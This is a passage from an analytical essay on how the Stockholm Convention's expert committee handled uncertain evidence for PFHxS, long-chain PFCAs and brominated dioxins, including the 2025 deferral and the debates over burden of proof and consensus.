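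The human studies were even harder to interpret. Most measured exposure and health at the same time, so they could not show which came first. People are also rarely exposed to PFHxS alone, because it forms as a by-product when manufacturers make PFOS. Measured ratios of PFHxS to PFOS in commercial products ranged from 3.5% to 14.2%, so people with a lot of one in their blood tend to have a lot of the other. Cholesterol rose with PFHxS among Canadian adults and among people living near an American chemical plant, but fell with it in a sample of the general US population. In a study of 10,456 children, attention deficit disorder was more common among those with more PFHxS in their blood. Its link with PFOA was weak, although the population had unusually high exposure to PFOA.

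Data on PFOS and PFOA could suggest what kinds of harm to expect from PFHxS, but not at what dose. In general, toxicity in this family rises with the length of the carbon chain, which would put PFHxS between PFBS and PFOS. That held for bacteria, whose membranes began to leak at 50 milligrams per litre of PFHxS but at only 0.3 of PFOS. It failed for tadpoles. PFHxS slowed their development at every dose tested, down to 0.01 milligrams per litre, while PFOS had a significant effect only at the two higher doses. The rule would also have wrongly predicted that PFHxS leaves the human body faster than PFOS.

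As with UV-328, experiments exposed animals to far more PFHxS than was found in remote wildlife. The lowest dose that lowered cholesterol in male rats produced about 44,000 nanograms of PFHxS per millilitre of blood serum. The highest level measured in the blood of Svalbard polar bears between 2000 and 2014 was 70 nanograms per gram, more than 600 times lower. But even in the high Arctic, the bears had about as much PFHxS in their blood as people living beside a fluorochemical factory in China. In one study, their PFHxS level was close to that of all PCBs combined.

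A member worried about this gap could have asked for the calculation that the Committee requested for chlorpyrifos four years later. The best reply would have been that a safety margin measured today is less reassuring for PFHxS than for chlorpyrifos, because PFHxS builds up for as long as releases continue. Suppose that factories release 10 tonnes a year of a chemical with a half-life of two months, the treaty's threshold for persistence in water. The amount in the environment levels off at about 2.4 tonnes. If the chemical never breaks down, there are 500 tonnes after fifty years, and the total keeps growing. A mistake about such a chemical would take a very long time to reverse. This doesn't show that the margin for PFHxS will run out, since much of the chemical may end up diluted in the deep ocean.

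The risk profile's executive summary states that PFHxS is persistent, bioaccumulative, toxic to animals and present far from where anyone uses it, and concludes that harm through transport is "therefore" likely. It does not invoke the lack-of-certainty clause, and it refers only to "adverse" effects, although Article 8 requires "significant" ones. The Committee had built most of its case from Annex D's flexible alternatives and read-across before any question about the clause could come up.

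### The longest chains

PFHxS had tested relatives with both shorter and longer chains, but not all the long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids did. The *Long chain PFCAs draft risk profile* reported magnification factors above 1 for acids with 9 to 16 carbons, in studies of top predators such as birds and mammals. There were no such data for longer chains, though researchers had found acids with up to 18 carbons in polar bears, herring gulls and peregrine falcons. The nine-carbon acid had an average half-life of 2.5 to 4.3 years in people.

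The proposed group included acids with up to 21 carbons. When the Committee took up the risk profile in September 2022, Kazuhide Kimbara of Japan and Jianxin Hu of China doubted that there were enough data on those with 19 to 21 carbons, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Their objection was stronger than any that could have been raised about the persistence of PFHxS. Estimating the properties of a six-carbon chain from those of four- and eight-carbon chains is interpolation, but estimating them for 21 carbons from data on 16 or 18 is extrapolation, and a trend can change beyond the last measurement. This one might, because very large molecules often pass through membranes less easily.

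The Committee adopted the profile at that meeting anyway. The risk of error seems small, since the fluorinated chain makes all of these acids persistent and a group that stopped at 18 carbons would still allow mixtures of slightly longer ones. These are reasons why a wide listing is convenient, but they don't make harm from a 21-carbon acid any more likely.

### The case for listing whole groups

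All four listings cover more than a single acid. The 2009 listing included PFOSF, the raw material for PFOS. The proposal for PFHxS went further, covering any substance that contains a particular fluorinated fragment and "potentially degrades to PFHxS". The POPs Review Committee's decision, *Perfluorohexane sulfonic acid (PFHxS), its salts and PFHxS-related compounds*, repeats this definition, which includes compounds that nobody has tested and some that nobody has made.

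The campaign paper IPEN's *PFHxS* made the case for a class-based listing and called PFHxS a "regrettable" substitute for PFOS. Broken into steps, the general argument for listing groups is roughly this:

1. Substances with the same kind of fluorinated chain are all extremely persistent.
2. Their precursors break down into the same few acids.
3. Closely related acids do similar kinds of harm.
4. If the treaty lists one substance, manufacturers will switch to a close relative.
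5. So the COP should list the group, precursors included, without waiting for tests on each substance.

Shared structure is the most secure premise, but people sometimes infer too much from it. On its own, it establishes only persistence, one of the treaty's four criteria. The carbon–fluorine bond explains why all of these chemicals last, but how long they stay in the blood and how easily they move from water into air also depend on the length of the chain and what is attached to its end.

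The premise about breakdown products is broadly sound, but the yields vary enormously. Judging from studies of PFOS, sunlight and chemical reactions would turn PFHxS precursors mostly into a different acid, PFHxA, with only about one molecule in eleven becoming PFHxS. Microbes would produce almost nothing but PFHxS. A precursor that mostly reacts in the air may therefore produce much less PFHxS than one that goes down a drain. Three Swedish sewage works discharged more PFHxS than they took in, which suggests that precursors were breaking down inside them. Defenders of a wide definition can argue that even a low yield matters when the product is permanent, because 1,000 tonnes of precursor at one part in eleven would still leave around 90 tonnes of PFHxS. That is a good argument for precursors sold in large quantities, but a weaker one for compounds made by the kilogram.

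The tadpole and bacteria results are a reason for caution when inferring one substance's hazard from another's. Two acids can harm the same organ at doses that differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and under Article 8 the Committee must decide whether significant harm is likely, so showing that some dose is harmful is not enough. Such inferences can understate harm as well as overstate it. For example, anyone who assumed that PFHxS was simply a weaker PFOS would have underestimated its effect on frogs.

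The fear of substitution has the best direct evidence. The POPs Review Committee cited production figures, in tonnes, from a factory in the Chinese province of Hubei:

| Year | PFOS | PFHxS |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 60 | 0 |
| 2009 | 30 | 10 |
| 2010 | 10 | 10 |
| 2011 | 10 | 30 |
| 2012 | 65 | 0 |

The COP restricted PFOS in 2009, and the factory moved into PFHxS within the year. A separate study estimated that the PFHxS flowing into Chinese rivers rose from 0.09 tonnes in 2013 to 21.6 tonnes in 2016. The COP did not list PFHxS until 2022, thirteen years after PFOS. But the 2012 figures show that the factory went back to PFOS when the market changed, so the listing was not the only influence on its choices.

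Another objection is that a chemical's likely use as a substitute is not evidence that it is harmful. A group listing might even block a substitute that is safer than the original. Substitution is better understood as making the consequences worse if a chemical is wrongly left out. A mistake about PFHxS would have mattered little if it had stayed a minor by-product, but once it was the obvious replacement for PFOS, the same mistake could have undone much of the benefit of the earlier ban.

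None of these objections defeats the argument for PFHxS, where the untested substances are similar to tested ones and the precursors have a known end product. The objections are stronger for broader groups of substances. One of the disputed points in 2025 was whether the same method works for brominated dioxins.

### Who pays for an uncertain boundary

When the COP defines a group by what its members might turn into, someone has to work out which products contain them. The British government's *Call for comments on indicative lists for long-chain PFCAs, PFOA and PFHxS* explains, for example, that the listing of long-chain acids extends to anything that can degrade or transform into them. A company that buys a sealant or a coated wire usually knows the product's trade name and perhaps a registry number, but not how the ingredients will change over decades in a river.

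Indicative lists are meant to help by giving the names and registry numbers of example substances that fall under a listing. They are not complete, and they aim to include substances that are theoretically possible but that nobody can yet make or sell. The definition in the treaty is still the binding rule, so a company can't treat a substance as permitted just because it is missing from the list.

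The Committee reviewed three of these lists in 2025, for PFOA, PFHxS and the long-chain acids. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that China's new member, Xuezhi Xiao, asked whether the lists were part of the convention and whether the COP had to adopt them. He also objected that some substances appeared on both the PFOA and long-chain lists, which he said could lead to findings of non-compliance. Andreas Buser of Switzerland and the chair, Peter Dawson, answered that the lists were only guidance.

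That answer is legally correct, but a customs officer with a list of registry numbers will probably still treat the list as the rule. One precursor can also break down into more than one acid, so there may be a chemical reason for it to appear in two listings. If those listings allow different exemptions, an importer needs to know which applies, because a mistake could mean a seized shipment or an expensive change of supplier.

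An observer from Sweden thought that certain fluorinated aldehydes and ketones did not belong among the long-chain acids. John Mumbo of Kenya wanted the lists to include each substance's uses, so that enforcement officers would know where to look. Buser said this would be impossible for so many substances. Plastics Europe, an industry association, asked for standard test methods, and Buser suggested collecting published methods and databases instead. The association's request was reasonable, because laboratories need a pure reference sample to measure a compound reliably, and none is sold for many PFHxS precursors. A government can therefore ban a substance without being able to detect it reliably in imported goods such as jackets.

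Manufacturers at the end of a supply chain have the most work to do. A car has about 9,000 components, and carmakers depend on suppliers who may not know which chemicals their parts contain, or may not reveal it until a law requires them to. Aerospace companies had already done a similar search for medium-chain chlorinated paraffins. They identified 82 registry numbers and then had to worry about other products that might contain the same substances. Small firms and countries with few laboratories are less likely to do such a search well. A long list of chemicals saves them some of the searching, and designers can use it to avoid a chemical before it goes into a product.

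The most heated dispute was over PFOS. The PFOA listing excludes it, so the drafters had prepared a separate list of PFOS substances to mark the boundary between the two groups. Xiao argued that the Committee had no mandate for this because the treaty already defines PFOS clearly. Martien Janssen of the Netherlands disagreed, and Dawson explained that the list was a by-product of the work on PFOA. The Committee removed the reference to the PFOS list from the decision and took note of the other three lists.

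The Stockholm Convention's *Call for information and follow-up to the twenty-first meeting* (2025) invited further comments on those three until 31 March 2026. Britain circulated another version in its *Call for comments on a revised indicative list for long-chain PFCAs* (2026). The lists were on the Committee's agenda again in September 2026, seven years after the COP had listed PFOA.

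## Burden of proof and consensus: the brominated dioxins deferred in 2025

For the fluorinated chemicals, the Committee often filled gaps in the evidence with data on related substances, and most members accepted the results. In 2025 it tried the same approach on a much larger group, the brominated dioxins, but could not agree. At least fifteen members wanted to go ahead, but three objected, and the Committee put off its decision for a year.

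### By-products that few people have studied

A dioxin molecule has two carbon rings linked by two oxygen atoms. In a furan, one oxygen atom and a direct bond link the rings. Bromine or chlorine can attach at eight positions, and chemists call each arrangement a congener. The versions with only chlorine were among the treaty's original twelve pollutants. In May 2024 Switzerland proposed adding the versions with bromine, or with both elements ("brominated dioxins" for short), to Annex C. The proposal passed screening that September.

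Nobody makes brominated dioxins on purpose, except in small quantities for research. They form when something containing bromine gets hot, for example in a waste incinerator, a metal smelter or a burning rubbish dump, and when factories make or recycle plastics that contain brominated flame retardants. Sunlight can produce them too. The POPs Review Committee's revised draft risk profile, *Polybrominated dibenzo-p-dioxins and dibenzofurans and mixed polybrominated/chlorinated dibenzo-p-dioxins and dibenzofurans* (2026), cites an experiment in which a flame-retardant textile contained about ten times as much brominated furan after 329 days in the sun as it did at the start.

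Andreas Buser of Switzerland, who drafted the profile, told members that up to 4,200 congeners were theoretically possible, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025). The counts in the revised draft add up to 4,810, of which 4,600 contain both bromine and chlorine. The drafters looked closely at 19 of the other 210 and at a selection of the mixed ones. Laboratories struggle to measure some congeners because they lack reference samples for them. There is also little incentive to study these chemicals, since no company sells them.

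### Read-across from the chlorinated dioxins

OECD guidance allows assessors to treat substances as a group when their properties are similar or change in a regular pattern with their structure. For toxicity, the drafters' argument goes roughly like this:

1. Chlorinated dioxins do much of their damage by binding to the aryl hydrocarbon receptor, a protein in cells that switches genes on.
2. Brominated dioxins bind to the same receptor.
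3. In animal tests, they cause the same kinds of harm, such as birth defects and damage to the immune system, at similar doses.
4. So a congener that nobody has tested is probably about as toxic as its chlorinated counterpart.

This argument is stronger than the one for PFHxS because it covers the dose as well as the kind of harm. Toxicologists already compare chlorinated dioxins using toxic equivalents (TEQ), multiplying the amount of each congener by its potency relative to the most toxic one and adding the results. For example, 2 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of a congener with a potency of 1 and 10 picograms of one with a potency of 0.1 make 3 picograms of TEQ. If the brominated and chlorinated versions have similar potencies, the same system works for both.

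Several participants disliked the method. Xuezhi Xiao of China said it could introduce uncertainties, and Amit Raj of India pointed to the lack of experiments and of studies in people. An observer from Russia opposed using models instead of experiments to identify hazards. An Austrian observer replied that read-across was acceptable here because the draft included evidence of the shared receptor.

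A Chinese observer made the more specific objection that some of the congeners have low toxicity, which is true. The evidence of high toxicity is mainly about congeners with bromine or chlorine at positions 2, 3, 7 and 8, and only 17 of the 210 purely brominated congeners have bromine at all four. But the treaty already deals with the same problem for chlorinated dioxins, since Annex C lists the whole family and expresses its toxicity in TEQ, which gives the weaker congeners less weight or none.

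Read-across could also underestimate toxicity, and Martien Janssen of the Netherlands asked why it would. The revised draft contains one possible reason. Mammals seem to break down some brominated dioxins more slowly than the chlorinated versions, so a dose would stay in the body longer.

The receptor is evidence only of toxicity, so for persistence the drafters combined half-lives of chlorinated dioxins with model predictions. Buser said that congeners with four to eight bromine or chlorine atoms definitely met the persistence criterion, those with two or three probably did, and those with one probably didn't. Inference is relatively safe for the mixed congeners because their properties lie between those of two better-known groups. This is interpolation, as was the inference about the persistence of PFHxS.

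### Evidence of transport, and of harm after it

Read-across from chlorinated dioxins is less reliable for transport. Bromine atoms are heavier than chlorine atoms, so brominated dioxins evaporate less readily and attach more to particles. An annex to the POPs Review Committee's revised draft gives half-lives in air that a computer program calculated from estimated reaction rates. These half-lives exceed the treaty's two-day threshold, and attachment to particles should make the real ones longer.

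Researchers have also measured brominated dioxins in air far from industrial areas, in pilot whales, and in remote soils formed from bird droppings. The drafters argued that the chemicals also travel on drifting plastic and inside migratory animals that have swallowed it, a route the Committee had accepted for UV-328. They added that flame retardants may reach remote regions first and turn into brominated furans there in sunlight. The Committee had accepted something similar for the precursors of PFHxS.

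Xiao called this evidence indirect and was unsure whether the molecules could travel far except inside migratory species. Janssen accepted that they could reach remote regions, but questioned whether the amounts were significant and noted the lack of information on natural sources such as fires. That gap matters because marine sponges, algae and bacteria may also make brominated dioxins. According to the revised draft, natural congeners usually have fewer bromine atoms, and in sediment from Tokyo Bay brominated dioxins were present before industrialisation, while brominated furans rose sharply only after the 1960s. Researchers can therefore often tell industrial pollution from natural production, though this doesn't show how far the pollution has travelled.

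Some of the most alarming evidence concerned local exposure. A child in Ghana who eats one egg from a hen kept beside an electronic-waste dump could exceed the recommended exposure for a year, according to a side event covered in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 29 September 2025* (2025). If so, these chemicals are dangerous in amounts that people actually eat. But Article 8 requires harm as a result of long-range transport, and this hen lived next to the source, as did the farm workers poisoned by endosulfan.

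Xiao and Raj wanted to fill this gap with a risk quotient, which is the estimated exposure divided by the exposure thought to be safe. A value above 1 is a cause for concern. Here the estimate would have to count only exposure from distant sources. Long-serving members said such a calculation was nearly impossible, and one of them could remember only a single listed chemical with enough data to prove the connection. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the Committee usually assesses the four properties separately and then infers that a chemical with all of them will do harm far from its source.

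Both sides had a point. The usual practice makes the finding on harm through transport almost automatic, even though Article 8 makes it separate from screening. But Article 8 requires only that such harm be "likely", which a committee can judge without a precise quotient.

### The argument in Rome

The Committee met in Rome from 29 September to 3 October 2025. Early in the week, a drafting group chaired by Lamin Jaiteh of the Gambia agreed that congeners with four to eight bromine or chlorine atoms met the criteria. By Friday the group still disagreed about transport and human health, and its text had brackets around both and around a proposed reference to scientific uncertainty. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that members quickly adopted every other decision that morning, but the argument over dioxins went on into the evening.

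Many members wanted to remove the brackets because brominated dioxins are so similar to the listed ones. Timo Seppälä of Finland pointed out that environmental harm alone would be enough, and the chair, Peter Dawson, confirmed this. The Committee could therefore have dropped the disputed words on human health, but the dispute over transport would have remained, and transport is a required part of the finding.

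Xiao, Raj and Hassan Azhar of the Maldives said the evidence did not convince them. Quoting from studies, Raj said that "little is known about these substances" and that more research was needed. Dawson ruled the studies out of the discussion because they were not in the draft and nobody had reviewed them. They would not have helped much anyway, because they showed only that little was known about the chemicals, and under the lack-of-certainty clause that is not a reason to stop a proposal.

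Xiao also argued that measures against chlorinated dioxins already control the brominated ones, and that separate monitoring would be expensive for little benefit. This is an argument about costs, which belongs in the risk management evaluation. Supporters argued instead that if the controls are the same, listing would cost little. In the threshold C1 / (C1 + C2), C1 is small because a needless listing would do little damage. But if existing controls already catch most of the pollution, failing to list would also do little damage, so C2 is small too. The overlap in controls therefore doesn't settle whether the threshold is high or low.

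Some participants suspected that opponents were really worried about later restrictions. Parties could reduce brominated dioxins by restricting the flame retardants that produce them, and those flame retardants are widely used in plastics. That would explain why a proposal with apparently low costs met such resistance, but it is speculation about motives.

### Who has to prove what

Nosiku Munyinda of Zambia asked the opponents for evidence that the criteria were not met, and said that a lack of scientific certainty should not delay the proposal. Xiao answered that the "burden of proof" was on those who wanted the proposal to proceed.

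Xiao was right that the clause leaves the burden of proof with a proposal's supporters. If opponents had to disprove harm, a proposal to list a chemical nobody had studied would pass automatically.

However, Xiao also said that the evidence was not strong enough, but that he did not deny that brominated dioxins travel or harm people. This objection concerns the standard of proof, which the clause does limit.

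Munyinda then asked the better question of what additional information would satisfy the doubters. Raj referred to the text of the Convention. Xiao mentioned the lack of studies on cancer in humans and the need to rule out local sources. The request about local sources was reasonable, because the Committee's finding has to be about transport. The request about cancer was much less reasonable, because people who breathe smoke from burning waste take in chlorinated and brominated dioxins together, and it would be very hard to work out which had caused a tumour. Article 8 doesn't require evidence of cancer, or of any harm to people. In practice, insisting on such studies comes close to insisting on full certainty.

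Because the Committee deferred the proposal, it also never applied the burden of proof. If supporters had failed to prove their case, the Committee should have set the proposal aside. Deferring it spared them a formal defeat but left Switzerland with no decision to appeal.

### Three options and a vote that nobody held

Dawson eventually summarised the choices as follows:

- Adopt the risk profile, start the risk management evaluation, and gather more information on the link between transport and harm. The Committee could revise the profile if necessary.
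- Defer the decision and gather more information.
- Defer the decision without gathering more.

The first option resembled the compromise on endosulfan in 2009. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists fifteen members who supported the option. Raj asked how the Committee could adopt something without consensus, and what would happen if no new information arrived after it had adopted an incomplete profile. The second question is serious because Article 8 has no procedure for withdrawing a finding once the next stage has begun, and members who have spent a year comparing control measures may be reluctant to reopen the finding. Supporters could answer that the COP would still make the final decision.

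Xiao opposed voting and refused to choose between options because that might look like a vote. He said that deferral was the usual result when members disagreed. Raj cited chlorpyrifos, which the Committee had deferred in 2022. Buser objected that earlier deferrals had followed disagreement over one of the four criteria, whereas this time all members but one accepted all four, and that member disagreed on human health. Dawson saw no consensus and proposed deferral. The proposal succeeded because the objectors could accept it and the majority did not insist otherwise.

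Under Article 19(6), adoption by vote would have required two thirds of the members present and voting. Of the thirty members who attended, fifteen had backed adoption and three had objected. The positions of the other twelve are unknown. Abstentions do not normally count as votes, so the result would have depended on how many of the twelve took a side.

| What the other 12 do | For | Against | Share in favour | Result |
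|---|---|---|---|---|
| All abstain | 15 | 3 | 83% | Adopted |
| 4 oppose, 8 abstain | 15 | 7 | 68% | Adopted |
| 5 oppose, 7 abstain | 15 | 8 | 65% | Not adopted |
| 5 support, 7 oppose | 20 | 10 | 67% | Adopted |
| 4 support, 8 oppose | 19 | 11 | 63% | Not adopted |

If all thirty members had voted, supporters would have needed five more votes. If nobody else had joined the supporters, the objectors would have needed five more votes to block them. The members who had not taken a side on record included Jaiteh, who had presented the draft with Buser, and the German and Dutch members, both from EU countries. Supporters probably had a good chance, but Janssen, the Dutch member, had expressed doubts.

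The Bulletin doesn't record anyone asking for a vote. The Committee had voted on endosulfan despite India's opposition, so members knew they could. Perhaps they thought agreement was worth a year's wait, especially on a chemical that existing controls already reduce.

The one-year deferral will probably delay any listing by two years, though. The next COP is part of a joint meeting in Panama from 19 to 30 April 2027, according to the Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the 2027 Meetings of the conferences of the Parties* (2026). If the Committee had adopted the profile in 2025, it could have finished the risk management evaluation in September 2026, in time for that meeting. Now the evaluation can't be ready until after the 2027 COP, and the following one is due in 2029. The deferral also leaves the 2027 COP without any new chemicals to list. IPEN called the delay "extremely disappointing"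 and warned that the chemicals would go on accumulating in people's bodies.

### What the 2026 draft offers the doubters

The Committee asked for more information on the link between transport and harm to people. Some participants worried that future objectors could cite the request as a precedent for requiring proof of that link.

The revised draft of February 2026 addresses the link most directly with the example of the Faroe Islands, a North Atlantic archipelago where people traditionally eat pilot whales. According to the POPs Review Committee, the brominated dioxins in whale blubber can already push consumption past safe limits. Unlike the Ghanaian eggs, this example shows that people in a remote region eat contaminated animals and that their exposure can exceed a safety limit.

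It still doesn't demonstrate harm. Safety limits include a margin, and the drafters wrote that eating the blubber "could" cause adverse effects, which is weaker than "likely". Whales also range over large areas, so some of their contamination may come from near a coast. But a doubter who asked for a risk quotient now has something close to one, for people whose exposure has no obvious local cause.

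The draft also gives estimates for ordinary diets in Britain, which range from 0.19 to 1.64 picograms of TEQ per kilogram of body weight a day. That is about 1.3 to 11.5 a week, compared with a tolerable intake of 2. Brominated compounds contribute about 30% of total intake. These figures strengthen the case that brominated dioxins add to an existing burden, but they don't show how much of the British exposure came from abroad.

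The draft overestimates by a factor of a thousand how much brominated dioxin the world's use of one flame retardant, TBBPA, could have released in 1999. It gives 7,700 kilograms, but a concentration of 63.6 billionths of a gram per gram in 121,300 tonnes comes to about 7.7 kilograms. The finding doesn't depend on this number, but the error could give people who already distrust the data another reason to doubt it.

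The proposed conclusion covers only congeners with four to eight bromine or chlorine atoms, the range the drafting group agreed on in 2025. The phrases "as a result of their long-range environmental transport" and "human health and" are still in brackets. Members could delete the second phrase and still have a valid finding, but without the first the finding would no longer meet the test in Article 8. The decision was due at the meeting of 21 to 25 September 2026, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC.22)* (2026).

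### Whether the clause can bind a committee that seeks consensus

Official accounts differ on what members disagreed about. The BRS Secretariat's *Experts defer decision on new dioxins* (2025) reported that the chemicals met all the criteria for a POP, but that members could not agree on whether global control measures were warranted. Japan's economy ministry, METI (2025), reported that members could not agree that the available information showed likely significant harm.

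Whether the deferral breached the clause depends on what members disagreed about. The clause does not cover disagreement about whether global action was warranted, because that is a policy judgement. If they disagreed about whether harm was likely, then on the narrow reading the clause had not yet come into play. The deferral looks like a breach only on Buser's account, in which almost everyone had accepted the science and the proposal stopped anyway. An objector can therefore stay within the clause by describing the disagreement in either of the first two ways.

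Even on the broad reading, the clause can't settle a disagreement between members. Article 8 sets no deadline for the finding, and no rule can oblige a member to feel convinced. The treaty settles disagreements by a two-thirds vote under Article 19(6), which lets members who accept the clause act on it over the objections of those who don't. But if members insist on consensus instead of voting, any one of them can hold out for more certainty than the treaty allows.

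A reasonable argument for consensus is that governments may cooperate more readily with a decision that their own experts supported. Their cooperation matters because cutting these by-products depends on how thousands of incinerators, smelters and dumps operate, many of them in China and India. But both countries can decline to ratify a new listing, so neither needed a veto in the Committee to avoid new duties. The veto mainly delayed a decision for other countries.

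One deferral with a specific request for evidence is probably compatible with the clause. A second deferral on the same grounds would be much harder to defend, because a proposal that members keep postponing for lack of proof is not proceeding. But only the Committee's own members could then enforce the clause, by asking for a vote.

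## How often uncertain proposals stall, and how they end

Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, Dechlorane Plus and chlorpyrifos got stuck at the risk profile before the brominated dioxins did, and the COP eventually listed all three. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's history of the Committee mentions no proposal that members finally rejected. So far, stalling has only delayed proposals, and the length of the delay has depended partly on the meeting schedule.

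### What a deferral costs

The table covers ten proposals that reached the risk profile stage. The last column counts from the meeting at which each passed screening.

| Chemical | Passed screening | Risk profile adopted | Progress at the risk profile stage | Listed | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins | 2006 | 2015 | No two-thirds majority in 2009 | 2017 | 10.5 |
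| Endosulfan | Oct 2008 | Oct 2009 | First attempt, by vote | Apr 2011 | 2.5 |
| PFHxS | Oct 2017 | Sept 2018 | First attempt | June 2022 | 4.7 |
| Methoxychlor | Oct 2019 | Jan 2021 | First attempt | May 2023 | 3.6 |
| Dechlorane Plus | Oct 2019 | Jan 2022 | Deferred once | May 2023 | 3.6 |
| UV-328 | Jan 2021 | Jan 2022 | First attempt | May 2023 | 2.3 |
| Long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids | Jan 2022 | Sept 2022 | First attempt | May 2025 | 3.3 |
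| Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins | Jan 2022 | Sept 2022 | First attempt | May 2025 | 3.3 |
| Chlorpyrifos | Jan 2022 | Oct 2023 | Deferred once | May 2025 | 3.3 |
| Brominated dioxins | Sept 2024 | Not in 2025 | Deferred to Sept 2026 | No | – |

Six of the ten passed at the first attempt and took between 2.3 and 4.7 years to be listed. Dechlorane Plus and chlorpyrifos were each deferred for a year but took no longer than the rest. Members had doubted the evidence that Dechlorane Plus does harm. Methoxychlor started at the same time and was not deferred, but the COP listed the two together. Chlorpyrifos likewise caught up with the long-chain acids and the medium-chain paraffins, whose risk profiles the Committee had adopted a year earlier. The Committee had meanwhile asked for more work on exemptions for the acids and on the chemical identity of the paraffins.

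This happens because the Committee normally meets every autumn, but the COP meets only every second spring, in odd years. A proposal needs at least three Committee meetings. One that passes screening in autumn 2023 can have a recommendation by autumn 2025, but the COP can't consider it until 2027, so a one-year deferral doesn't delay the COP's decision. For one that passes screening in autumn 2024, as the dioxins did, the same deferral delays the decision by two years.

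The meeting schedule also delayed the listing of PFHxS. The Committee finished reviewing the chemical in 2019, but the COP did not list it until June 2022, after the pandemic had disrupted both bodies' meetings.

Endosulfan was the most bitterly contested chemical in the table, but its review was among the quickest because members voted. Short-chain paraffins took four times as long. The sample is small and the two chemicals differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that proposals slow down mainly when there are too many doubters to outvote, or when nobody tries to outvote them.

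Reviews that cite the lack-of-certainty clause do not seem to move faster or slower than others. The Committee's decision on endosulfan cites it. The PFHxS risk profile does not, and members settled for a reference to the precautionary approach in the UV-328 profile, yet the Committee adopted both at the first attempt. Members also tend to use such wording after someone has objected, so even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret.

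### Twenty-two recommendations, twenty-two listings

By October 2025, the COP had listed all 22 of the pollutants that the Committee had recommended, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. That is a strong record for a treaty with 186 parties, but it doesn't rule out a fair amount of disagreement. If each recommendation independently had a 90% chance of being accepted, all 22 would be accepted about 10% of the time. The decisions were also not independent, since the COP often settles several listings as a package.

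One possible explanation is that the Committee has good judgement, but the COP's approval is poor evidence of that because governments mostly rely on the Committee's own documents. Later research would be a better test. The COP does not appear to have reversed any listing on scientific grounds, and before 2025 it had never reopened one to add an exemption. But there is little reason to pay for studies to clear a chemical after a ban, when its makers have moved on to something else, and Article 8 describes how to add a chemical but not how to remove one.

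A cautious Committee would produce the same record. If members hold back anything that governments might refuse, the COP sees only proposals it is likely to accept. The nine years that short-chain paraffins spent at the risk profile stage fit this explanation, as does the dioxin deferral. UV-328 and the 21-carbon acids fit it less well, because members let them through despite doubts about the evidence.

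Parties also select strong candidates before the Committee sees them. Preparing a nomination takes a lot of work, so governments first check a chemical's properties, production volume and general relevance, as Scheringer, Ashta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correspondence on "The Stockholm Convention at a Crossroads"*. This selection probably accounts for much of the record. Because of it, we can infer little from the record about how the Committee would handle a series of weak nominations.

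The COP's voting rule may matter as much as any of this. Listing under the Rotterdam Convention needs consensus, which endosulfan failed to get in 2008. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025) reports that governments in the Rotterdam Convention have agreed that paraquat, a weedkiller, and chrysotile asbestos meet all the criteria, but have failed to list them at meeting after meeting. In 2023 they listed one chemical and failed to list six others. At the joint meetings of 2025, governments agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos under the Stockholm Convention but could not agree to list it under the much milder Rotterdam one. Chlorpyrifos is an imperfect comparison, since a government might see little point in regulating the same pesticide twice. Asbestos and paraquat are better comparisons, and they suggest that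 if any single government can block a listing, it can fail even when the expert committee is right about the criteria.

### The charge that nominations have become too weak

In a 2024 article describing the convention as "at a crossroads", the environmental scientists Wania and McLachlan argued that so many chemicals can now pass screening that it hardly works as a filter. They warned that more listings would follow, that many countries would be unable to implement them, and that governments might stop accepting the treaty. UV-328 was one of their main examples. Like the industry observer at the 2021 screening, they thought the argument about plastic litter could be made for any chemical found in floating debris. They also suggested that the UV-328 in remote seabirds could have come from fishing gear used nearby, and that the case for harm relied on one unusually high measurement.

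A second dispute concerns D4, D5 and D6, three volatile silicon compounds used in cosmetics and to make silicones. *Are Cyclic Volatile Methylsiloxanes POPs?*, a paper from May 2024, criticises a proposal to nominate them. It accepts that transport matters but objects that hardly any of the material is deposited in remote places. A gas that drifts to the Arctic and breaks down in the air does not end up in fish. The paper is especially critical of the argument that the amount deposited is irrelevant to the nomination, because the test in Article 8 is whether a chemical is likely to do harm *as a result of* its transport.

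That objection seems legally correct. A half-life in air above two days can help a volatile chemical through screening, but it doesn't measure how much of the chemical reaches living things. Chlorpyrifos presented the opposite problem, because it was found in Arctic animals despite its short half-life in air. McLachlan (2018), in *Can the Stockholm convention address the spectrum of chemicals*, had already proposed giving models a larger role in screening. Models that predict concentrations in remote places would help with the siloxanes, but less with chemicals whose basic properties are in dispute.

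Scheringer and colleagues replied to the "crossroads" article that screening is groundwork for the risk profile, so it can be useful without rejecting many chemicals. If many chemicals pass, they argue, then many are a cause for concern, and countries need more help implementing the treaty rather than fewer nominations. They add that every party has an equal right to nominate, and that talk of "too many" nominations challenges this equality. This last argument is weak, because a government with the right to nominate a chemical can still do so on poor evidence.

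Their new data on UV-328 came from a 2025 study of plastic pellets from beaches around the world, which found UV-328 and related additives on remote islands. These pellets are the raw material for plastic goods and escape from coastal industrial areas, not from fishing boats. The finding is good evidence for a distant source and fills part of the gap in the risk profile. Hideshige Takada, who co-wrote the study, also signed the reply and had argued for the plastic route before the Committee in 2021, so the defence is not independent of the original case.

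The argument about the high measurement is partly about whether the Committee should use the median, as Wania and McLachlan wanted. Additives are very unevenly spread through plastic, so a bird that has swallowed more than a hundred pieces may carry a lot of UV-328 while one that has swallowed a few carries none. Suppose that 10 birds in 100 carry 500 units each and the other 90 carry nothing. The median is zero, which hides the problem, so the high values should count. But the reply goes further and treats them as "exactly what matters" once long-range transport has clearly caused them. The Committee also needs to know whether 500 units hurts a bird and how many birds carry that much, and showing that a measurement is genuine doesn't answer either question.

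The Committee had only one risk profile on its agenda in 2025 and two new nominations to screen in 2026, so fears that it will receive too many nominations seem premature. Governments show clearer signs of strain. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) called medium-chain paraffins the most challenging group dealt with under the treaty, because they have so many uses and such a complicated chemical identity. A few months later, members from Kenya, the Maldives, China and India warned that developing countries might struggle even to answer questions about these chemicals.

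### The charge that review is too slow

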